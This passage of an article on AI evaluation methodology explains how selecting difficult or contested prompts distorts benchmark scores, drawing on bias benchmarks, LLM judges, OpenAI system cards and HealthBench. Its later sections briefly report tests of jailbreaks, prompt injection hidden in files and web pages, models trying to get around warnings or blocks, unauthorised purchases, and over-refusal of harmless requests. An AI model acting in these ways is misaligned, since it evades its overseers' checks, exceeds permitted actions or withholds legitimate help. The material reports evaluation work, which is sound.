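| Grok 4.3 | 53% | 25.2% | 71.5% |

The same model can look nearly neutral or heavily biased depending on the measure. GPT-5.5 scored 90% on Anthropic's prompts, but only 38% when the judge looked for 38 techniques of subtle bias, such as adding caveats to only one side. One model gave a long list of harms when asked to criticise Christianity, but when asked to criticise Islam, it declined to make a blanket attack and offered a shorter criticism that carefully separated the religion from its followers. GPT-5.5 was also the judge for all these results, although Phan and colleagues report that other judges ranked the models in the same order.

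Grok 4.3's 53% is far below the 96% that Anthropic reported for Grok 4. The model, its settings and the grader all differed, so the two figures don't show how much Grok itself changed.

### Equal treatment can still be bad treatment

In VAL-Bench, a model that refuses both prompts in a pair counts as consistent and earns the highest possible score for that pair, even though neither user gets any help. Gupta and colleagues therefore report refusals separately. They also accept that a model can score well while consistently expressing values that many people consider undesirable.

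Phan and colleagues describe a similar trade-off between their measures. A model that answers every political prompt with the same cautious overview does well on sentiment and badly on helpfulness, while one that enthusiastically adopts whatever view the user asks for does the reverse. When they gave Claude models Anthropic's published instructions for being even-handed, sentiment consistency rose and helpfulness consistency fell by about the same amount. The average of the two hardly changed, so anyone who saw only the average would miss the effect.

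For their helpfulness measure, the researchers have the judge score each answer separately as unhelpful, partly helpful or helpful, then average the scores. A model that fully helps one side and refuses the other therefore gets the same score as one that partly helps both, so the measure doesn't test consistency, despite its name.

Combining refusals with other differences in one score can also obscure what a model is doing. *Poli-Bias* (2026) tests models on legally equivalent situations involving different countries. Qwen3.5-122B rejected the premise of the question for only one of the two countries in 22.3% of pairs, and Qwen3.5-397B did so in 14.2%. No other model exceeded 2.8%. Leaving out refusals and rejected premises greatly reduced both Qwen models' bias scores, which means that much of their apparent bias came from whether they accepted the question.

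Different consistency tests can favour opposite behaviour. Suppose one user asks for an essay in favour of rent control and another asks for an essay against it. A model that writes two equally strong essays does well by Anthropic's standard but badly by VAL-Bench's, because the essays express opposite views. A model can still do well on both tests, because VAL-Bench has the model explain its own beliefs, while many of Anthropic's prompts only require an argument. It could write both essays and decline to claim either view as its own. Claude Opus 4.1 scored well on both, with 66.1 on VAL-Bench and 95% on Anthropic's test.

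An evaluator who uses paired prompts also assumes that the two sides deserve similar treatment. That is often reasonable for a question of values, such as how to weigh liberty against equality. On a factual question, the evidence may strongly favour one side, and a model could present equally strong evidence for both only by inventing some or leaving some out. The evaluator can therefore check the accuracy of each answer as well as the difference between them. Anthropic notes that there is no agreed definition of political bias.

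### What LLM judges can tell about split prompts

CoVal and all of these paired tests use language models to judge answers. *Evaluating Language Models in Realistic Conversational Contexts* tests how well that works when people disagree. Its dataset, UPHELD, contains conversations written by professional writers about everyday tasks such as fixing a printer or choosing a personal trainer. Models wrote alternative replies, and five people compared each one with the writer's original. They rated its content on a five-point scale and its style on a three-point scale, and judged whether it was a reasonable reply.

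The researchers grouped the replies by how many raters had chosen the most common label, then measured how often an LLM judge matched that label:

| Raters who chose the most common label | Human agreement | LLM judge, five-point scale | LLM judge, yes or no |
|---|---|---|---|
| All five | 1.00 | 0.63 | 0.93 |
| Three or four | 0.69 | 0.38 | 0.80 |
| Two | 0.47 | 0.34 | 0.755 |

On both scales, the judge agreed with people less often when people agreed less with each other. This drop looks smaller for yes-or-no verdicts partly because a guess between two options is right more often than a guess among five. The winner of five yes-or-no votes always has at least three, so the bottom row, where the winner has only two, presumably groups the replies by their ratings on a finer scale. Two people who rate a reply 4 and 5 have chosen different labels but may both think the answer is "yes". Asking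 the judge to explain its verdicts made little difference overall, and lowered agreement on the unanimous replies.

The researchers interpret disagreement among raters as a sign that an item is difficult. Difficulty implies that there is a right answer for a better judge to find, but some prompts may not have one. Suppose a perfect judge always picks the answer that most of the population prefers, and the evaluator compares its verdict with the majority vote of five random raters:

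| Split in the population | How often the perfect judge matches the five raters' majority |
|---|---|
| 90/10 | 99% |
| 70/30 | 84% |
| 60/40 | 68% |
| 50/50 | 50% |

Even a perfect judge would appear to get much worse on contested prompts, because a small panel often picks the less popular answer, so lower agreement alone doesn't show that a judge is bad.

UPHELD also contains good evidence of real judging errors. When all five people agreed on a label, the judge chose a different one 37% of the time on the five-point scale. A simple automatic comparison of the texts' meanings also correlated better with people's content ratings (0.58) than the best LLM judge did (0.40).

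The gap between the judge and the human raters was largest where people agreed. On the five-point scale, it was 37 percentage points for unanimous replies and 13 for the most divisive ones. This suggests that the extra drop on divisive replies came mainly from the lack of a clear human answer. The comparison slightly favours the human raters because their own votes helped decide the most common label. UPHELD is also mostly about whether two replies to a practical question are alike, so its figures may not apply to disputes about politics or religion.

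Adding raters can show which of the two explanations is right. If twenty new people mostly agree, the judge may have missed a widely accepted answer. If they also split, a better judge won't produce a single answer that satisfies them.

Evaluators should also check a judge on the kind of prompts they intend to score. Suppose a judge matches people on 93% of 900 agreed prompts and 75.5% of 100 contested ones. Its overall agreement is 91%, which would overstate its agreement on a test made only of contested prompts. Its mistakes on those prompts may not cancel out, because LLM judges often pick a winner where people split and can consistently favour one kind of answer.

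It is more reliable to ask the judge narrower questions, such as whether an answer cites a real trial or describes the main objection to a policy. People's ratings can then determine how much weight each feature gets. For the car ban, the judge would check whether an answer takes a side and whether it explains the other one, and the evaluator would calculate the results separately using the sixty raters' weights and the forty's. If A wins with one set of weights and C with the other, the evaluator can publish both results along with the ratings behind them.

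## What a score on a selected set says about ordinary use

Once an evaluator has chosen the prompts and a scoring rule, the result still applies only to prompts chosen in the same way. If a chatbot fails on 20% of a set of difficult prompts, someone who sends an ordinary request doesn't face a 20% chance of a bad answer. To estimate that chance, the evaluator also needs the difficult prompts' *prevalence*, which is their share of real use, and the chatbot's failure rate on everything else:

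overall failure rate = prevalence × failure rate on difficult prompts + (1 − prevalence) × failure rate on the rest

Suppose difficult prompts make up 0.5% of use, and the chatbot fails on 20% of them and 2% of the rest. The overall failure rate is then 2.09%, with 0.1 percentage points coming from the difficult prompts (0.005 × 20%) and 1.99 from the others.

If an update halves the failures on difficult prompts, the overall rate falls only to 2.04%. To have an 80% chance of detecting the improvement at the usual 5% significance level, an evaluator would need about 1.3 million random prompts for each version, but only about 200 difficult ones. Developers can therefore use a selected set to see improvements that they would almost certainly miss with an ordinary sample.

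A contribution of 0.1 points can still matter. On a service with 5 million conversations, it means 5,000 bad answers a day, which would be a serious problem if they were about overdoses. The same people can also get bad answers repeatedly. Someone with a rare illness may send mostly difficult prompts and so see a failure rate closer to 20% than to 2%.

### Counting rare conversations

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates how often conversations with ChatGPT involve signs of psychosis or mania, suicide and self-harm, or emotional reliance on the chatbot. It warns that small differences in measurement can greatly change the figures for such rare events, and compares the problem to testing for a rare disease.

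Suppose 100 of every million messages show signs of a crisis. An automatic detector catches 90 of them, but it also wrongly flags 0.1% of the other messages, or about 1,000. Only about 8% of the roughly 1,090 flagged messages are real cases, and counting them all would suggest a prevalence of 0.109% when the true figure is 0.01%.

An evaluator who knows the detector's error rates can correct for this:

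prevalence = (share flagged − false alarm rate) ÷ (share of real cases caught − false alarm rate)

With the correct false alarm rate of 0.1%, the formula gives 0.01%. If the evaluator believes the rate is 0.05%, the formula gives 0.066%, more than six times as high. Checking the flagged messages by hand would reveal the false alarms. Finding the missed cases is much harder, because a reviewer would have to read about 100,000 unflagged messages to find one.

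Estimates of failures in ordinary use also depend on whether prevalence is counted by user or by message. OpenAI estimated that 0.07% of users in a given week and 0.01% of messages showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. On a service with 100 million weekly users, 0.07% would be 70,000 people. An evaluator who has measured failures per message should multiply them by the prevalence among messages.

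### OpenAI's tests of sensitive conversations

Because these conversations are so rare, OpenAI also ran tests on more than 1,000 difficult ones in each area. It chose examples especially likely to draw a bad response. An automated grader checked whether each answer followed OpenAI's guidelines on good and bad behaviour. The table compares the August 2025 version of GPT-5 with the October 2025 update. The last two columns show how much less often the update broke the guidelines.

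| Area | Share of weekly users | Share of messages | Compliance on the difficult test | Fall in failures, difficult test | Fall in failures, real traffic (estimate) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis, mania and similar symptoms | 0.07% | 0.01% | 27% to 92% | 89% | 65% |
| Suicide and self-harm | 0.15% | 0.05% | 77% to 91% | 61% | 65% |
| Emotional reliance | 0.15% | 0.03% | 50% to 97% | 94% | 80% |

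In two of the three areas, failures fell considerably more on the difficult test than in real traffic. A developer who had seen only the test would have overestimated the improvement for users. The traffic estimates are also imperfect because they depend on a detector finding the right conversations.

The 8% failure rate for psychosis and mania comes from conversations chosen for their difficulty, while the 0.01% of messages that involve these conditions includes easy ones too. Multiplying the two gives eight failures per million messages, which could be a large overestimate. If a tenth of these messages were as hard as the test, and the model failed on 1% of the others, the failure rate within the group would be 0.1 × 8% + 0.9 × 1% = 1.7%, or 1.7 failures per million messages overall. The prevalence in the weighted sum has to describe the same kind of prompt as the test, but developers are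 much more likely to know how common a subject is than how common its hardest cases are.

Psychiatrists and psychologists also reviewed more than 1,800 responses. They found 39% to 52% fewer undesirable answers from the new model than from GPT-4o, an older model than the one in the table. Any two reviewers agreed 71% to 77% of the time on whether a response was desirable.

An agreement rate of about 75% could arise in different ways. If 85% of clinicians would approve of each response and 15% would reject it, two clinicians would agree about 75% of the time. They would also agree 75% of the time if all clinicians agreed on half the responses and were evenly split on the other half. In the second case, half of this set of worst-case conversations would also be contested, and a single compliance rate would not show that.

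### Difficult prompts in the 2026 system cards

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), which reports safety tests of the model at its release, describes a set of "Production Benchmarks" based on difficult conversations from real use. After models had come close to the maximum score on its older tests, OpenAI built these benchmarks around cases in which its existing models weren't yet giving ideal responses. OpenAI warns that error rates "are not representative of average production traffic." It used nearly the same description in its August 2026 update on GPT-5.6. The *Addendum to GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), published that October for GPT-6.1 Terra, also includes a section on difficult prompts.

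The Astra card has similar warnings about its other selected tests. To measure factual errors, OpenAI uses conversations in which users of its earlier models reported a mistake. Models tend to get these prompts wrong, so OpenAI expects the error rate to be much higher than in normal use. The set also leaves out any error that nobody noticed. A chatbot could make fewer of the mistakes that users recognise while making as many unnoticed mistakes about medicine or law as before.

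For mental health, the card describes simulated users who react to what the chatbot writes over a long conversation. OpenAI checks every reply, whereas its standard tests check only the last one. The simulated users are deliberately difficult, so the results don't show how often a real conversation goes wrong.

GPT-6 Astra's improvement over GPT-5.6 Sol depends on the test. In office tasks designed to lead a model into mistakes such as unauthorised purchases, harmful outcomes fell from 18.8% to 3.4%, or by 82%. When both models had the instructions users get by default, which tell a model when to ask for permission, the rate fell from 8.0% to 3.0%, or by just over 60%. In OpenAI's simulation of how Astra would behave on its employees' own coding tasks, higher-severity warnings fell by about 53%.

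The improvement was smallest on the tasks closest to ordinary work. These tests measure different kinds of behaviour, so the choice of tasks may explain only part of the difference. OpenAI notes that its employees' work differs from what outside users do.

### Four health scores for one model

HealthBench, OpenAI's medical test, shows how much a score can change depending on what the evaluator selects. The full version has 5,000 conversations and scores answers against criteria written by doctors. HealthBench Hard keeps 1,000 conversations that were difficult for leading models when OpenAI built the test. HealthBench Consensus keeps only criteria that doctors agreed were important. HealthBench Professional is a separate test based on how clinicians use chatbots.

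The Astra card gives these scores out of 100, adjusted for the length of the answers:

| Version | GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.6 Luna | GPT-5.6 Terra | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consensus | 95.6 | 95.1 | 95.1 | 95.5 | 95.5 |
| Professional | 51.8 | 55.7 | 57.7 | 60.5 | 64.7 |
| Full | 56.5 | 55.8 | 57.0 | 57.0 | 58.3 |
| Hard | 31.5 | 32.0 | 32.7 | 33.1 | 36.6 |

Astra's score could accurately be reported as 95.5% or 36.6%, depending on the version of the test. The higher score, on Consensus, means that Astra nearly always meets the relatively few requirements in that version, not that its medical answers are nearly perfect.

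The selection of prompts also affects how different the models look. The five scores are within half a point of each other on Consensus, but they span 5.1 points on Hard and 12.9 on Professional. GPT-5.5 is nominally first on Consensus and last on both Hard and Professional. *OpenAI Brings Improved Health Responses To Free ChatGPT* (Southern, 2026) reports OpenAI's claim that the free model GPT-5.5 Instant performs comparably to its frontier models on the company's health evaluations. The significance of that claim depends heavily on which evaluations OpenAI used.

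An evaluator can use the weighted sum to work out a model's average on the conversations outside the hard set. Before the length adjustment, Astra scored 56.9 on the full test and 34.2 on the hard fifth of it, so its average on the other 4,000 conversations was about (56.9 − 0.2 × 34.2) ÷ 0.8 = 62.6. The same calculation for GPT-5.6 Sol gives 61.7. Astra gained 3.1 points over Sol on the hard conversations and 0.9 on the rest, so the hard fifth accounts for nearly half of its overall gain.

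The length adjustment matters as much as the choice of conversations. A long answer has more chances to meet the criteria, so OpenAI subtracts points for every 500 characters above 2,000 and adds points for shorter answers. On the full test, the rate is 2.99 points per 500 characters. Without the adjustment, GPT-5.6 Terra would come first on that test with 58.7, GPT-5.5 second with 58.4, and Astra third.

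#### The worst of several answers

HealthBench's *worst-of-k* measure takes the lowest of k scores for each prompt and averages them across prompts, so it selects among answers instead of prompts. Suppose each of a chatbot's answers has an 80% chance of scoring 80 and a 20% chance of scoring 20. Its ordinary average is 68. The chance that five answers to a prompt all score 80 is 0.8⁵, or about 33%, so its worst-of-five score is about 0.33 × 80 + 0.67 × 20, or 40.

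The score of 40 describes the worst answer that five people with the same question would receive, not the answer a typical user would get. The score falls as k grows, so two worst-of-k scores are comparable only if they use the same k.

OpenAI uses a similar measure for *jailbreaks*, which are prompts written to get around a chatbot's refusals. In one test on the Astra card, the model passes only if it resists all of a set number of attempts. This reflects the position of an attacker, who can keep trying and needs to succeed only once. In a related test by the security company Gray Swan, outsiders tried to hijack the model with instructions hidden in files and web pages. The estimated chance that at least one of 15 attempts would succeed was 8.5% for Astra and 27.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

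### How selection changes a ranking

Evaluators often make a test harder by keeping the prompts that particular models fail, a method known as *adversarial filtering*. This can put those models at a disadvantage. Suppose models A, B and C are equally good. Each fails 200 of 1,000 prompts, the same 200 each time the test is repeated, and each model's failures are unrelated to the others'.

| Model | Failure rate, all 1,000 prompts | Failure rate, 200 prompts that A failed | Failure rate, 360 prompts that A or B failed |
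|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20% | 100% | 56% |
| B | 20% | 20% | 56% |
| C | 20% | 20% | 20% |

The last column compares A and B fairly, because both had the same influence on the selection. But C looks far better than either, even though it's no better. If C is a developer's new model and the test consists of its old models' failures, the developer could mistake this effect for progress.

Real models share many weaknesses, so the advantage would usually be smaller. If all three had failed on the same 200 prompts, C would score the same as the others on any selection.

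OpenAI acknowledges this effect in its jailbreak tests. Automated attackers wrote the prompts to defeat earlier models, and the card describes the lower scores of GPT-5.5 Thinking and GPT-5.6 Sol as expected. Some of Astra's lead therefore comes from how OpenAI built the test. The same concern applies to the Production Benchmarks, which also started from older models' failures. For a fairer comparison, an evaluator can use an equal number of failures from every model, including the new one, or choose prompts using models that aren't in the ranking.

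Filtering can also leave the order of the models unchanged. For its GPT-5.2 system card, OpenAI took examples from StrongREJECT, the benchmark of harmful requests, and removed those on which all its models had been consistently safe. Suppose a set has 300 prompts and every model passes the same 200. If model A fails 10 of the other 100 and model B fails 20, removing the 200 lowers A's pass rate from 96.7% to 90% and B's from 93.3% to 80%. The order stays the same because every model loses the same number of passes.

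This holds only for the models used in the filtering. A later model might give a dangerous answer to one of the 200 deleted prompts, and the filtered test would not show it. Filtering also concentrates the grader's mistakes, because a prompt stays in the set if the grader wrongly fails even one answer. OpenAI investigated why GPT-5.2 Instant scored lower than GPT-5.1 Instant on the filtered set and found that some of the errors were the grader's.

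Choosing prompts on which models disagree has similar effects. If three models pass a prompt and one fails it, the prompt enters the test, so a model that often differs from the others will account for many of the prompts. A model from outside the group will also fail some prompts on which the group agreed, and the test will include none of those.

### Difficulty as a property of the prompt

*Item response theory*, which psychologists developed for educational tests, offers a way to tell general difficulty apart from one model's particular weakness. In its simplest form, each model has an ability θ and each prompt has a difficulty b:

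P(pass) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(b − θ))

This is the Bradley-Terry formula that Arena uses to rank chatbots, with a prompt in place of the opposing model. Here are the predictions for model A, with an ability of 1, and model B, with an ability of 0:

| Prompt difficulty | A passes | B passes | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| −3 (easy) | 98% | 95% | 3 points |
| 0.5 (medium) | 62% | 38% | 24 points |
| 4 (very hard) | 5% | 2% | 3 points |

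Prompts that nearly every model passes, or nearly every model fails, are little help in comparing models. As models improve, evaluators need harder prompts to tell them apart, as happened with HealthBench.

In this model, harder prompts change the size of the gap between two chatbots but never their order. If A beats B overall but clearly loses on a difficult set, difficulty alone can't be the reason. A reversal like that is a good reason to read the prompts and check whether the set includes too many of A's past failures, tests a subject that A handles badly, or contains contested prompts on which the raters prefer B's policy.

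Longer versions of the formula also estimate how sharply the chance of passing rises with ability. If stronger models fail on a prompt more often than weaker ones, the reference answer may be wrong, or the rubric may reward something other than ability. Evaluators can use this estimate to find faulty prompts, but they need results from many models to make it reliable.

Arena took another approach when it added a ranking for hard prompts in 2024. A language model checked each prompt against seven criteria, including how specific and complex it was and whether it required specialist knowledge. Arena later added a category for expert-level prompts. Selecting prompts by their content doesn't directly penalise the models that failed on them, and the prompts still come from Arena's users. But a prompt that looks demanding can be easy for a chatbot, and the ranking covers only the kinds of difficulty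 that the labelling model can detect.

### Small sets that grow old

If a chatbot passes half of a test, the standard error is 7 percentage points with 50 prompts and 2.2 points with 500. The 95% margins are about ±14 and ±4 points, so 50 prompts are too few to distinguish a chatbot that passes 50% from one that passes 60%.

A larger set doesn't remove the other sources of error. With 1,000 prompts and a compliance rate of 92%, the margin of error is only ±1.7 points, but clinicians who agree on about three in four responses could easily differ by more than that about the true rate. Uncertainty about how common difficult prompts are can also matter more than sampling error. In the example at the start of this section, testing 500 difficult prompts would put their 20% failure rate within ±3.5 points, so they would add between 0.08 and 0.12 points to the overall failure rate. If their prevalence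 could be anywhere from 0.25% to 1%, they would add between 0.05 and 0.2 points, even if their failure rate were measured perfectly.

Selected sets also become less useful as models improve. OpenAI designed its sensitive-conversation tests to prevent nearly perfect scores, but the first updated model reached 97% on emotional reliance. In the Astra card, OpenAI dropped two tests of hidden instructions because recent models scored nearly perfectly. OpenAI also suggests there that the original HealthBench, then more than a year old, is close to the point where differences between leading models' scores are mostly noise, and recommends HealthBench Professional instead.

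When evaluators replace a test set, the new scores are no longer comparable with earlier ones. If a model passes 98% of the old test and its successor passes 85% of a harder one, the successor isn't necessarily worse. OpenAI therefore retests its older models on the current set and advises against comparing scores between cards. An evaluator could also keep running a small part of the old test to check whether a new model has started failing on prompts everyone considered solved.

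#### Training towards the test

Developers also use what they learn from difficult prompts to train their models. OpenAI says that its guides to sensitive conversations help it train and measure its models. This is a sensible way to improve a chatbot, but a model trained on a guide will tend to do well when a grader applies the same guide. If the guide leaves out something important, such as how an answer reads to a frightened teenager, a model can reach 92% compliance and still do badly on it. The clinicians' review is a useful check because the clinicians could object to an answer that the guide allowed.

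A developer can also raise a selected score in ways that make the chatbot worse on other prompts. A chatbot that refuses every request mentioning a knife will do very well on a set of violent requests, but it won't help a cook who asks how to use one. The Astra card therefore reports how often the model refuses harmless requests alongside how safely it handles harmful ones, and Astra did better than GPT-5.6 on both. OpenAI ran a similar check on "safety summaries", which help ChatGPT recognise risks that only become clear over time. Users had no meaningful preference between everyday answers written with and without them.

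Keeping some of the test separate from training gives better evidence that an improvement is general. Half of the prompts in each of Astra's fixed jailbreak tests came from an attacker that OpenAI hadn't used to generate training data. After training had finished, OpenAI also wrote two of its tests of whether Astra respects restrictions. In one, GPT-5.6 Sol tried to get around a warning or a block in 64% of runs and Astra in 19%. Astra couldn't have trained on those examples, although its training may have included similar situations.

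### What to publish with the score

Scores on selected prompts often reach the public with little explanation. TechRadar's *OpenAI says GPT-6.2 is better at following complicated instructions in ChatGPT* reports that GPT-6.2 followed instructions in 78.1% of "particularly challenging prompts", compared with 62.5% for GPT-6. If the models were equally good on all other prompts, the overall improvement would be 0.8 points for someone whose use was 5% such prompts and 7.8 points for someone whose use was half. A reader can't tell which figure is closer to ordinary use without knowing how OpenAI chose the prompts and how common they are.

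A report on a selected set should give seven pieces of information. The example is an invented test of questions about medicines:

| What to state | Example |
|---|---|
| Selection rule | From a random month of medicine questions, every prompt on which at least 7 of 20 raters preferred the less popular of two answers |
| Who or what disagreed | Practising UK pharmacists, each rating the same two answers |
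| Size | 400 prompts |
| Prevalence | 0.3% of all messages that month, with a plausible range of 0.2% to 0.5% |
| Scoring rule | An answer passes if at least 14 of 20 new pharmacists find it acceptable |
| Result and uncertainty | 71% pass, with a 95% interval of 67% to 75% |
| Overall average | 94% pass on 2,000 random prompts from the same month, with a 95% interval of 93% to 95% |

When describing the selection rule, evaluators should name any models whose answers or failures influenced the choice of prompts, so readers know which models the selection could disadvantage. They should also say whether they confirmed the disagreement among raters with new raters, since a few votes can make an ordinary prompt look contested. If the scoring rule uses weighted criteria, as CoVal's does, they should include the weights in the report so that others can change them.

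OpenAI's 2025 report on sensitive conversations gives more of this information than most reports do. It describes how OpenAI chose the difficult conversations, gives the approximate size of each set, estimates prevalence among users and messages, and reports how often clinicians agreed. It doesn't give margins of error for the compliance rates or an overall average for the same models. Its prevalence figures cover all conversations of each kind, so a reader can't calculate how often users have the difficult ones.
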